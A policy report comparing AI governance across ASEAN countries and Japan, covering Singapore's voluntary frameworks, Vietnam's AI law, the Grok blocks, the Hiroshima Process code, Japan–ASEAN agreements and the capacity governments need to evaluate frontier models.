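Singapore has no general AI law. Its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), publishes voluntary frameworks, and sector regulators apply their existing powers to AI. The Health Sciences Authority, for example, regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device.

IMDA released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. An AI agent can plan a task and carry it out with other software, for example by issuing a refund or changing a customer's record, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone notices them. IMDA recommends that companies limit an agent's powers in advance, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. A travel agency might let an agent search for flights and hold seats without approval but require a clerk to approve any refund above $200. IMDA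 also warns that people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much. This is a problem for the framework, which relies heavily on human approval for the riskiest actions.

Singapore's frameworks share most of their principles with the OECD's, but IMDA designed the practical steps itself. It has also mapped its testing framework, AI Verify, against American and ISO standards so that companies can reuse work done for one of them. This improves interoperability, the degree to which compliance with one jurisdiction's AI rules counts towards compliance with another's. IMDA can revise a framework without parliamentary approval, which partly explains why Singapore had guidance on AI agents so early.

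Singapore does pass binding rules for narrow problems. A 2024 amendment to its election laws bans realistic deepfakes of candidates during an election period. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order platforms to take them down.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, show how unusual this mix is. They studied places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use and regulate AI. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country among them. From 8 June to 30 July 2026, the team searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They coded each provision under four headings:

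- assessment of systemic risks
- evaluation and verification
- prohibitions, and monitoring for breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

When a full search under a heading found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Only 22% of the provisions the paper covers are in binding law. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's, although the paper's abstract mentions only the EU.

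Only Singapore, the EU, Japan and Kenya have economy-wide instruments under all four headings. But Schwab and colleagues group Singapore with India as countries that publish methods without requiring anyone to use them. They found one firm commitment on evaluation, Singapore's 2023 pledge that the government itself will test frontier models. IMDA's 2024 framework for generative AI proposes a channel for reporting incidents, but the channel is not yet operating. Like every other AI safety institute in the sample outside the EU, Singapore's has no power to act on what it finds.

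The study's method probably understates the force of Singapore's rules. The team coded what documents require, not how companies respond to them, and a bank may treat its supervisor's guidance as an order. A Japanese expert told the team that companies in Japan treat ministry guidance this way. The sample also leaves out Vietnam, so the study can't compare a comprehensive law in the region with the other rules. Vietnam's law might not have scored highly, since it has no separate duties for general-purpose models.

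### From guidelines towards legislation

Malaysia published its National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics in September 2024. Six of the seven principles closely match the six that Microsoft publishes for its own AI work, including fairness and accountability. The seventh is the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. The match suggests that company codes may have shaped the region's norms along with government ones, though it does not prove copying. The guidelines are voluntary, but in late 2025 the digital ministry was drafting an AI governance bill that it hoped to finish by mid-2026.

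Thailand started with the European model and then moved away from it. A 2022 draft decree sorted AI into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk systems, much as the EU's proposal did at the time. In 2025, the Electronic Transactions Development Agency consulted on new principles that dropped the fixed lists and would instead leave sector regulators to decide which uses to ban or treat as high-risk in their own fields. These regulators know their sectors, but a field with a slow or weak regulator may end up with no list at all. The agency kept some European ideas, including a duty on foreign providers of high-risk AI to appoint a local representative.

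In the Philippines, members of Congress have filed many competing AI bills, several of which would create a national AI body, but none had become law by the start of 2026. Existing agencies moved faster. In December 2024 the National Privacy Commission issued an advisory on how the country's 2012 data privacy law applies to AI systems. For the May 2025 elections, the Commission on Elections issued a binding rule, limited to campaigning, that required candidates to disclose their use of AI in campaign material and prohibited deepfakes.

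All three countries have found it easier to extend an existing law to AI than to pass a new one. Existing laws also come with agencies that already have inspectors and powers, but these agencies can address only harms within their remit. For example, a privacy commission can act if a chatbot leaks medical records, but it has no obvious role if the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

### Indonesia's presidential route

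Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023. The circular lists values such as inclusivity, transparency and accountability, but sets no penalties of its own. In August 2025 the ministry published a white paper on a national AI roadmap for public comment. It also prepared two presidential regulations, one to adopt the roadmap and one on AI ethics, but the president had not signed either by the start of 2026.

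A presidential regulation does not need a vote in parliament, so it can be much quicker than a statute, and it can give every ministry tasks and deadlines. But it can do less than a statute. It cannot create a new AI crime, because Indonesian law reserves criminal penalties for statutes and regional regulations. The financial regulator, OJK, is also independent of the cabinet and writes its own rules for banks. The roadmap will therefore depend on ministries and regulators to turn its goals into duties.

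Indonesia has taken ideas about AI governance from several sources. Its 2020 AI strategy bases AI ethics on Pancasila, the five principles of the Indonesian state. The government later worked with UNESCO to assess how ready the country was for AI. The most enforceable ideas came from Europe. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 gives people a right to object to fully automated decisions, similar to the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. None of these texts sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

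On 10 January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia and the Philippines did the same within days. None of the three countries had an AI law, so their governments used their powers over online content. They restored access over the following weeks, after xAI promised new safeguards.

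The blocks are probably the region's clearest example of enforcement against a frontier developer. They were fast, and they got a response from a company with little other reason to listen to the Indonesian government. But a block cuts off every user and comes only after the harm has happened. Unless the government can test the model itself, it also has to rely on the company's word that the problem is fixed.

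### The remaining members

Brunei's communications regulator has issued a voluntary AI guide that draws on ASEAN's. Cambodia published a draft national AI strategy in 2025. Laos has had a law on electronic data since 2017, and Myanmar's military government brought a cybersecurity law into force in 2025, but neither law sets safety duties for AI. Timor-Leste had no general data protection law when it joined ASEAN, so its officials don't yet have one to extend to AI, as the Philippines and Indonesia have done.

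### One credit-scoring model in three countries

Suppose a bank has built a model to score applicants for small personal loans. The model approves or rejects each application without a loan officer, and the bank wants to launch it in December 2026.

In Singapore, the bank does not have to register the model or get a permit for it. Under 2018 principles from its supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the bank should be able to justify any personal attributes the model uses and should let customers ask for a review. In November 2025, MAS proposed fuller guidelines under which banks would keep an inventory of their AI systems, rate the risk of each, and test and monitor them accordingly.

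In Singapore, the bank's own staff do the checking, and MAS can inspect their work. Departing from a MAS guideline is not an offence, but it can worsen MAS's assessment of how risky the bank is, which can be expensive for the bank. After repeated digital outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS required it to hold extra capital and, in November 2023, barred it from new business ventures for six months. If a bank mishandles personal data, the data protection commission can also fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore.

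Vietnam's rules are the most specific. Automatic credit decisions are on the high-risk list, so the bank must classify the model, prepare a dossier, notify the ministry through the portal and complete a conformity assessment. Tilleke & Gibbins report that Decision 33 specifies for each type of system whether an outside body must certify it or the provider may assess it. Because the bank is launching within six months of the list taking effect, it has until 1 March 2027 to comply. If it had already been running the model before 15 August 2026, it would have until 1 September 2027.

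The ministry can inspect the model, suspend it or order the bank to reclassify it. The bank must also compensate anyone the model harms, even if the bank has followed the rules. The bank might avoid most of these duties by having a loan officer make each decision, with the score as advice. Under the EU's AI Act, a lender generally cannot avoid the high-risk duties this way.

Vietnam is also preparing a second set of rules, for AI in banking. In August 2026 the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, was drafting a circular that would classify banks' AI systems by risk, according to Vietstock's *Central bank enhances oversight of AI in banking operations* (2026). The draft covers credit institutions, branches of foreign banks, payment firms and credit information companies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Staff expected to send it to the central bank's governor by the third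 quarter, as Viet Nam News' *Banking sector takes measures to ensure safety in AI era* reported. According to the State Bank of Vietnam, the national AI strategy promotes automated credit scoring, although the government has put this kind of system on its high-risk list.

In Indonesia, the bank must follow OJK's general rules on information technology and risk. It also follows OJK's 2025 guidance on AI governance for banks, which has less legal force. The data protection law requires an impact assessment before the bank makes automated decisions that significantly affect people. If the bank buys credit scores from a fintech firm instead of building its own model, that firm needs OJK's approval to operate as an alternative credit scorer.

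OJK's supervisors can examine the Indonesian model as part of their ordinary work, and can warn the bank or restrict its business if they find its controls inadequate. The data protection law allows fines of up to 2% of annual revenue, but the agency that should impose them did not exist at the start of 2026, more than three years after parliament passed the law.

An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects has different options in each country. In Singapore, she can ask the bank for a review and then complain. In Vietnam, she can claim compensation if she can show the decision caused her a loss. In Indonesia, she has a legal right to object to the automated decision but may struggle to find an authority to enforce that right.

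### The four stages compared

The international texts a government endorses are a poor guide to what it does at home. Vietnam passed a comprehensive AI law without endorsing any of the AI summit declarations, while Singapore endorsed all of them and chose not to have a general AI law. The table leaves out ASEAN's own texts, which every member has endorsed.

| Country | Endorsement | Transposition | Implementation | Enforcement |
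|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | No summit text | Voluntary guide | Communications regulator promotes the guide | No AI-specific penalties |
| Cambodia | Paris, New Delhi | Draft strategy (2025) | Not begun as of early 2026 | None |
| Indonesia | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi | Ethics circular (2023); bank guidance (2025); presidential regulations unsigned in early 2026 | OJK for banks; communications ministry for online services | Blocked Grok under online content rules |
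| Laos | No summit text | No AI-specific rules as of early 2026 | Not begun | None |
| Malaysia | No summit text | Voluntary guidelines (2024); bill in drafting in late 2025 | National AI Office | Blocked Grok under online content rules |
| Myanmar | New Delhi | No AI-specific rules as of early 2026 | Not begun | None |
| Philippines | Bletchley, Seoul, New Delhi | Privacy advisory and election rules (2024); bills pending in early 2026 | Privacy and election commissions | Blocked Grok; privacy and election law |
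| Singapore | OECD principles and all summit texts | Voluntary frameworks; sector guidance; election deepfake law | IMDA, MAS and other sector regulators | Banking, privacy and election law |
| Thailand | Paris | Guidelines; draft principles for a law (2025) | Electronic Transactions Development Agency gives advice | No AI-specific penalties as of early 2026 |
| Timor-Leste | No summit text | No AI-specific rules as of early 2026 | Not begun | None |
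| Vietnam | No summit text | AI law (March 2026), decree and high-risk list | Portal open since August 2026; main deadlines in 2027 | Can suspend or recall systems; the law sets no fine amounts |

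## Japan's approach at home and its work with Southeast Asia

Like Vietnam, Japan has an AI law, but it relies on voluntary compliance, as Singapore does. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act has no fines, risk classes or banned uses. Since October 2025, Japan has offered ASEAN a series of AI agreements that follow the same voluntary approach.

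### The AI Promotion Act

When the government drafted the Act, it worried mainly that people in Japan were using too little AI. In an official survey for fiscal 2024, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. Most of the Act's 28 articles therefore give tasks to the state, such as funding research, sharing computing facilities and training people.

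Under Article 7, companies that develop AI, sell services based on it or use it in their business must try to follow the Act's principles and must cooperate with the government's AI measures. Japanese statutes often include duties to try, which officials can cite even though failure is not an offence. The duty to cooperate has firmer wording, but breaking it carries no penalty either.

Under Article 16, the government can investigate cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights. It can then give the companies involved guidance, advice or information. The article doesn't allow it to seize documents, fine anyone or order a product off the market.

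If a recruitment website's AI ranked women below equally qualified men, officials could ask the company how the system works and advise it to retrain the model. If the company refused, they would have to rely on another law. Japan already prohibits employers from discriminating by sex when they recruit, so labour officials could pursue the employers who used the ranking, but they might not be able to act against the website.

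The Act also created an AI strategy headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. Its first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Angeline Tan and Kei Koga write in Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN's vision for "Co-Creating" AI* that the plan treats cooperation with ASEAN as necessary to Japan's AI ambitions.

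Public money may give the government more influence over one developer than the Act does. The government has committed up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years to a Japanese foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. A consortium led by SoftBank will build it. The project gets ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). Officials could make safety tests a condition of those later payments.

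### Business guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

Companies get most of their practical instructions from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which the economy and communications ministries first published in April 2024, a year before the Act. The guidelines have ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and apply them separately to developers, providers and business users. If a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, the developer should check the training data for bias, the provider should explain the tool's limits, and the hospital should use it within those limits. Under the guidelines, developers of advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima Process code.

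Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body that also works on cybersecurity. It develops test methods, publishes guidance and works with similar bodies abroad, including on joint tests of models. It had about 30 staff in 2025, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the British institute. In the basic plan, the government promises to strengthen Japan's institute.

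The institute's evaluation guide lists what companies should check, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy, robustness and the quality of training data. A separate guide explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies can use both guides without contacting the institute. The institute cannot stop a model's release or demand access to it, so it gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

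Japan's clearest move towards tighter rules in early 2026 was in privacy law. In January the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, published plans to introduce administrative fines for serious misuse of personal data and to let companies use some personal data for AI development without asking for consent. The plans did not add penalties to the AI Promotion Act.

### How far goodwill goes

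The case for Japan's model depends largely on companies treating ministry guidance as binding, a habit that Schwab and colleagues' Japanese expert described. A bank or carmaker deals with the same officials for decades and has good reason to stay on friendly terms. Guidelines are also easy to change. The ministries revised theirs twice within a year of publication, and at the start of 2026 they were working on additions for AI agents and robots.

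This argument is weaker for a company based in California, which may lose little by displeasing a Japanese ministry. Two early cases involved such companies. In October 2025 the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from infringing copyright, after users made clips that closely resembled Japanese anime. Masaaki Taira, the digital minister at the time, suggested that the government might use the Act if OpenAI did not comply voluntarily. But OpenAI had already promised to give rights holders more control.

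The second case was Grok, a chatbot that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked in January 2026. Japan's Cabinet Office instead asked X, the social network that hosts it, to improve its safeguards against sexualised images of real people. The responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider every option if X didn't. By then the company had announced new limits on such images, following the Southeast Asian blocks and a formal investigation in Britain.

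Both companies were under pressure from elsewhere, so these cases don't show what a Japanese request can achieve alone. Japan may even have benefited from other governments' tougher powers. Japan's approach looks weakest where nobody outside the company can see the problem. If a developer's own tests showed that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, the Act would not require the developer to tell the safety institute or delay the release.

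### What the Hiroshima Process asks of developers

The Hiroshima Process began after the G7 summit in the city in May 2023, and G7 leaders endorsed its code of conduct that October. The code sets out eleven actions for developers:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
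3. Publish each system's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Protect models against theft, hacking and insiders.
7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety and social risks.
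9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Help develop international technical standards.
11. Control the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under the code's first and most demanding action, developers should test whether their models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, be used for offensive hacking, copy themselves, or train other models. They should combine internal testing with independent external testing. But the code doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release, so two companies could run very different tests on similar models and both say they follow it.

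At first nobody collected evidence that developers were following the code. The OECD opened a reporting framework for this purpose in February 2025. An organisation that chooses to take part fills in a questionnaire with seven sections, covering risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, content provenance, safety research and wider social benefit. It might have to explain, for instance, how it classifies risks and whether outsiders test its systems. The OECD publishes the answers online but doesn't check that they are true.

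Twenty organisations reported in the first round, published in April 2025. Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce reported from the United States. The others included small consultancies and a school in South Korea. Meta and xAI were absent, as were all Chinese and Southeast Asian developers.

An official in Manila can read the reports for free to see how several major suppliers say they manage risk. Before her ministry buys a chatbot, she could compare their answers and ask a supplier why it left a question blank. But she would learn little about any particular model, because the questions are mainly about company practices, and she would also be relying on each company's description of itself.

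### The Friends Group

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting in May 2024. It is a voluntary group of governments that support the aims of the process, and governments outside the G7 can join. By the end of 2025 it had 60 members, nine of them from ASEAN, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (2026). Myanmar and Timor-Leste were the only ASEAN countries that had not joined.

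The group includes Brunei, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam, so it covers more of the region than the AI summits did. Japan's long-standing ties with these governments may have encouraged them to join. It probably also helped that joining placed little burden on them, since their countries have few or no developers of advanced systems.

Membership can still be useful. The group held its second in-person meeting in March 2026, and these meetings let officials from countries such as Laos question people who helped write the code. But membership is only an endorsement and does not commit a government to write the code into national law or ask its suppliers to report to the OECD.

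### Three agreements with ASEAN

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed the ASEAN–Japan Co-Creation Initiative for AI in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, five days after taking office. The Japanese foreign ministry's *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists four pillars, under which Japan and ASEAN would develop AI for social problems, cooperate on strategies and laws, train people, and support local-language models and data systems. The second pillar includes the Friends Group as a channel for cooperation on governance.

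Japan's ministries described the initiative more candidly in Japanese. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025) calls AI a technology that now affects national power and bears directly on security. It also lists two aims missing from the English sheet, which are to help Japanese companies expand abroad and to bring ASEAN's growth into Japan's economy. Japan's commercial interest could benefit Southeast Asia, since a company that wants customers in Jakarta has a reason to make its product work in Indonesian. But it could also draw Japan towards projects that sell Japanese systems and away from, say, training inspectors who might find fault with them.

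The second agreement is the joint statement the digital ministers adopted in Hanoi on 15 January 2026. Besides the plan to match the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's Expanded Guide, ASEAN and Japan agreed to match Japan's own business guidelines with both ASEAN guides. They also agreed to work on safety benchmarks and testing methods through ASEAN's AI working group, and to cooperate with ASEAN AI Safe on capacity building.

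Matching Japan's guidelines with the ASEAN Guide could save companies some work. A Japanese firm that has documented its risk checks under the guidelines could see which parts of the Guide those checks cover. But if it sold a high-risk medical tool in Hanoi, it would still have to go through Vietnam's own procedure, because matching voluntary texts doesn't require one country's regulator to accept another's paperwork.

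Takaichi announced the third agreement at the ASEAN–Japan summit in Manila on 17 November 2026. The two sides launched a Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership to look for ways to deal with new AI vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026).

The meeting lasted about an hour, and the official summary adds little. 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), a Japanese news report, draws on the version from the prime minister's office. In that version, Takaichi links the partnership to weaknesses created by AI's rapid development and promises to work with ASEAN on exploring solutions to pressing problems. Neither news report mentions a budget, staff, a timetable or a first project. The joint statement leaders adopted that day was about economic resilience.

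The word "vulnerabilities" suggests the partnership may deal mainly with cybersecurity, where Japan already trains Southeast Asian officials. It might also cover testing models for dangerous capabilities, but that would require different experts and some access to the models. Japan and ASEAN have not yet published a work plan, so the partnership is still a statement of intent.

### Money, staff and training

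The ministries' own plans contain few sums, but they make it possible to separate existing programmes from promises.

| Programme | In place or scheduled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN–Japan ICT Fund | $2.1 million in Japanese contributions since 2009; more promised for 2026 | Any share for AI safety |
| ASEAN–Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre | Cyber exercises since 2018; AI courses planned from June 2027 to May 2031 | Cost; dates are provisional |
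| Khmer language model | Japan–Cambodia memorandum, January 2026 | Budget and safety testing |
| Safety benchmarks and testing methods | Named in the 2026 work plan and joint statement | Japanese staff, funds and timetable |
| Co-Creation Initiative | Four pillars; use of existing aid projects with private companies | Total budget |
| AI Safety and Security Partnership | Announced in November 2026 | Budget, staff and projects |

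The ICT Fund is the only item with a figure, and Japan's contributions to it average only about $120,000 a year. Japan plans to spend up to 3,000 times the fund's total on the SoftBank-led model. The comparison shows how small this dedicated digital fund is, though it is a little unfair because Japan also supports the region through the Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund and JICA, its aid agency.

The cybersecurity centre is the most concrete route for AI safety training. It already runs exercises for government officials and operators of critical infrastructure. From 2027 it would add courses on AI security, development and governance, and admit small companies and startups. An official from Laos could then go there to learn how attackers trick a chatbot into revealing private records.

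However, the timetable has a gap, because JICA's current support for the centre ends in February 2027 and the new project would start in June at the earliest, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In January 2026 the ministry was still working out the cost. It planned to coordinate with other Japanese agencies so that support could continue, but most of the AI training is at least six months away.

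Japan also supports research through ASEAN IVO, a network in which its national communications laboratory works with 107 institutions in ten ASEAN countries. The network has run 52 joint projects since fiscal 2016. These cover areas such as farming, disaster prevention and health, so they build general technical skill more than the ability to test AI. The ministry planned to approve proposals from Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar in 2026 to narrow the gap with richer members.

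The agreement on a Khmer language model could be especially useful to Cambodia, which might struggle to pay for such a model itself. Tan and Koga call the project modest in scale but important. A model trained on good Khmer text should make fewer mistakes in Khmer than one trained almost entirely on English. But it won't necessarily be safer, since a model that writes Khmer well can also write clear instructions for fraud. Cambodia would also need safety tests in Khmer.

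### Offers from Australia, South Korea and the EU

Other governments made similar offers in Manila. On 16 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a digital cooperation package to lower technical and regulatory barriers, develop AI safety standards and train workers. He gave little detail on how Australia would fund or implement it, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

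Australia's domestic plans are firmer than Japan's. Its government intends to put AI safety standards before parliament in early 2027. The standards would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development. If parliament passes them, Australian evaluators could have legal grounds to examine models that people in Southeast Asia also use. ASEAN governments would benefit if Australia shared the results, which it has not yet promised to do.

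South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed an "ASEAN-ROK AI Companionship Initiative" the same day, according to *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN* (Yi, 2026). Lee emphasized access, promising that Korea would lead efforts to let everyone benefit from AI, according to *President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN* (Theresia, 2026). Neither report includes a budget.

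An earlier Korean proposal gives some reason for optimism. In 2025 Lee called for closer work between Korean police and ASEANAPOL, the region's police cooperation body. A year later Yi described a project with working groups, training and visits to national anti-scam centres. The police had a specific crime to fight and existing counterparts to work with, whereas the AI initiative does not yet have a defined task. Korea does have relevant legal experience from its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and imposes binding safety duties on developers of very large models.

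The EU has the strongest rules of these partners, and European officials toured Asian capitals in 2023 to win support for similar ones. ASEAN chose a voluntary guide instead. The EU and ASEAN have since published a joint guide that shows companies where their model contract clauses for data transfers match. In November 2024, the EU's AI Office and Singapore agreed to share information and cooperate on testing and standards.

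Singapore has its own testers and can make good use of such an agreement, but Laos would get much less from it. The EU influences the region more through its market, since the AI Act also binds Southeast Asian companies that sell there. Japan offers easier terms and more attention to training, but it has no comparable legal power over companies in the region.

### Who shapes the programmes

Tan and Koga see "co-creation" as a change from the old donor-recipient relationship. Japan had already emphasised equality with Southeast Asia in the Fukuda Doctrine of 1977, but cooperation then mostly meant Japanese aid. ASEAN and Japan adopted the new term in 2023, when several ASEAN economies had grown strong enough to contribute more themselves. Similarly, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (2026) contrasts Japan's "made-to-order" approach with the ready-made systems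 that the United States and China promote.

Japan proposed the Co-Creation Initiative, and its communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, presented the 2026 work plan in Hanoi, where ASEAN members supported it, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan* (2026). Hayashi also proposed the joint statement, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development* (2026). According to the ministry's *ICT国際戦略の推進*, Japan designed the work plan with its own companies' overseas expansion in mind.

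ASEAN governments can negotiate with Japan. According to the Mission of Japan to ASEAN's *Outcomes of the ASEAN-related Summit Meetings* (2025), Japan's ambassador to ASEAN travelled to Kuala Lumpur before the October 2025 summit to settle the wording of the outcome documents. VietnamPlus' *PM attends 28th ASEAN–Japan Summit* reported that ASEAN members asked at the summit for help with DEFA, which they were then negotiating. Three months later, the joint statement included cooperation to promote DEFA.

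The wording of the Hanoi statement also suggests some ASEAN influence. The Japanese ministry's summary names only the Hiroshima code as a basis for making AI safer, while the adopted text puts three ASEAN documents and a United Nations resolution ahead of it. The summary also includes cooperation with "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute. The full statement doesn't mention one and provides for safety cooperation through ASEAN's working group and initiatives such as ASEAN AI Safe. The ministry may have shortened the text to suit a Japanese audience, but the full version gives ASEAN's institutions a much larger role.

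Another clause supports the free flow of data but requires it to comply with national laws. That protects governments, such as Vietnam's, that want to keep control over some data. A further clause promises only to "explore" links between ASEAN members and the Friends Group, although nine of the eleven members had already joined. This wording let Myanmar and Timor-Leste accept the statement without agreeing to join.

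Recipients also have some say over projects. Of four recent ICT Fund projects in the work plan, Indonesia proposed two, one on data for automated driving and one on monitoring radio spectrum. Japan proposed the others, a symposium on 5G equipment and a workshop for cyber response teams. An equal right to propose projects will favour the stronger members, because Indonesia has enough specialists to write and defend a proposal, while Timor-Leste may need help even to identify what to ask for.

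Japan continued to promote the initiative in October 2026 with an online session at an ASEAN AI summit, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản chủ động thúc đẩy hợp tác AI với ASEAN* (2026). 日本時事新聞 describes Japan as pitching "vertical AI", meaning systems built for one industry, and "physical AI", such as robots. Japanese companies have strengths in both. ASEAN leaders praised the Co-Creation Initiative by name in Manila a month later, so they evidently see some value in Japan's offer.

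ASEAN governments can amend Japan's proposals and add some of their own, but Japan still sets most of the agenda and decides what to fund. Japan's high standing in regional trust surveys makes this arrangement easier to accept. Tan and Koga think Japan could be a more neutral partner than the two big powers. But Japan is an American ally and a member of the US-led Pax Silica group, so some governments may not regard it as neutral when a project involves chips or sensitive data.

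## What it takes to apply a safety norm, and where capacity falls short

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models. To apply that norm, a government needs legal authority to require a test, access to the model, people who can evaluate it, computing power, test data and a way to act on the results. Singapore has most of these, while its neighbours have some, but rarely the most expensive ones.

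### What an evaluation requires

Few governments have the legal authority to require evaluations of general-purpose AI models. Schwab and colleagues found only two binding evaluation duties on companies that build them, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Vietnam's ministry can inspect and suspend high-risk systems, but the country's law sets no separate duties for general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before release in collaboration with their developers. A government can therefore test models without a statute if it has something to offer developers. Britain offers a large team that may find a dangerous flaw before the public does, but Laos has no such team.

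What a government can test depends on its access to the model. Anyone can pay to use a finished chatbot and record its answers, so a ministry in Timor-Leste could already do this. But it would be testing the model with its safeguards on, and it couldn't tell from a refusal whether the model is capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent. To find that out, testers usually need a version with weaker safeguards, and for most leading models only the developer can supply one.

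Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a partial way around this. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A laboratory in Bandung would not need any company's permission to measure how much such a model helps a hacker, and the results would give it a fair idea of what the best closed models could do about half a year earlier. They would not show what the newest closed model can do, though, and cyber results may not carry over to biology.

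Evaluators are harder to find. An evaluation team needs machine-learning engineers, specialists in the danger it is testing for (such as virologists or hackers), and someone who can judge whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. Chua and colleagues blame low wages and the lack of a training pipeline for the shortage of AI specialists in countries such as the Philippines.

*AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, a University of Cambridge policy brief by Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cites much larger numbers from UNESCO's country reports. Those reports project a shortage of nine million technology workers in Indonesia by 2030 and 80,000 AI professionals in Thailand, and find that nearly 90% of Filipinos lack basic computer skills. These figures describe whole workforces or populations, while a national testing team needs perhaps thirty people. Indonesia surely has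 thirty people who could do the work, but the ministry has difficulty hiring them because banks and technology firms want them too and can pay them more.

The less computing power testers use, the less they can trust a result that suggests a model is safe. The British institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, an AI agent trying to break into a network may fail on its first ten attempts and succeed on its two hundredth, so a regulator that can afford only ten attempts would record the model as safe.

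Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore are building data centres quickly, but a data centre in Johor doesn't give the Malaysian government any computing power of its own. Companies own most of the machines and rent them to customers, and foreign governments control the supply of the best chips. A regulator that needed computing power would have to pay the market price or negotiate a share.

Test data is the easiest of the six to borrow. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Singapore gives away Project Moonshot, a tool for testing generative AI. The most sensitive test questions, such as those on biological weapons, stay private because publishing them would help both attackers and developers who want to train a model to pass. Governments in the region also have to supply what nobody else will, including tests in their own languages and records of local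 accidents. Officials and researchers told Roupakia and colleagues that poor-quality data and a lack of testing standards were problems in much of the region, and that fragmented databases delay public services in Indonesia.

Several governments can respond to a bad test result, at least crudely. Vietnam can recall a system, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within days of one another. Any ministry can refuse to buy a product. But no government in the region has published the test score at which it would take any of these steps against a frontier model, so an official who received a worrying report would have to use their own judgment to decide whether it justified cutting off millions of users.

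### Budgets and staff

Britain is an extreme comparison. Its institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, describes it as the largest and best-funded team in its field.

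A draft of Japan's AI plan in late 2025 called for roughly doubling its institute's staff of about 30 "immediately", The Legal Wire reported. The cabinet adopted the plan that December, including a call for more staff, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). Doubling would bring the staff to about 60, which is still fewer than the technical staff alone at the institute in London.

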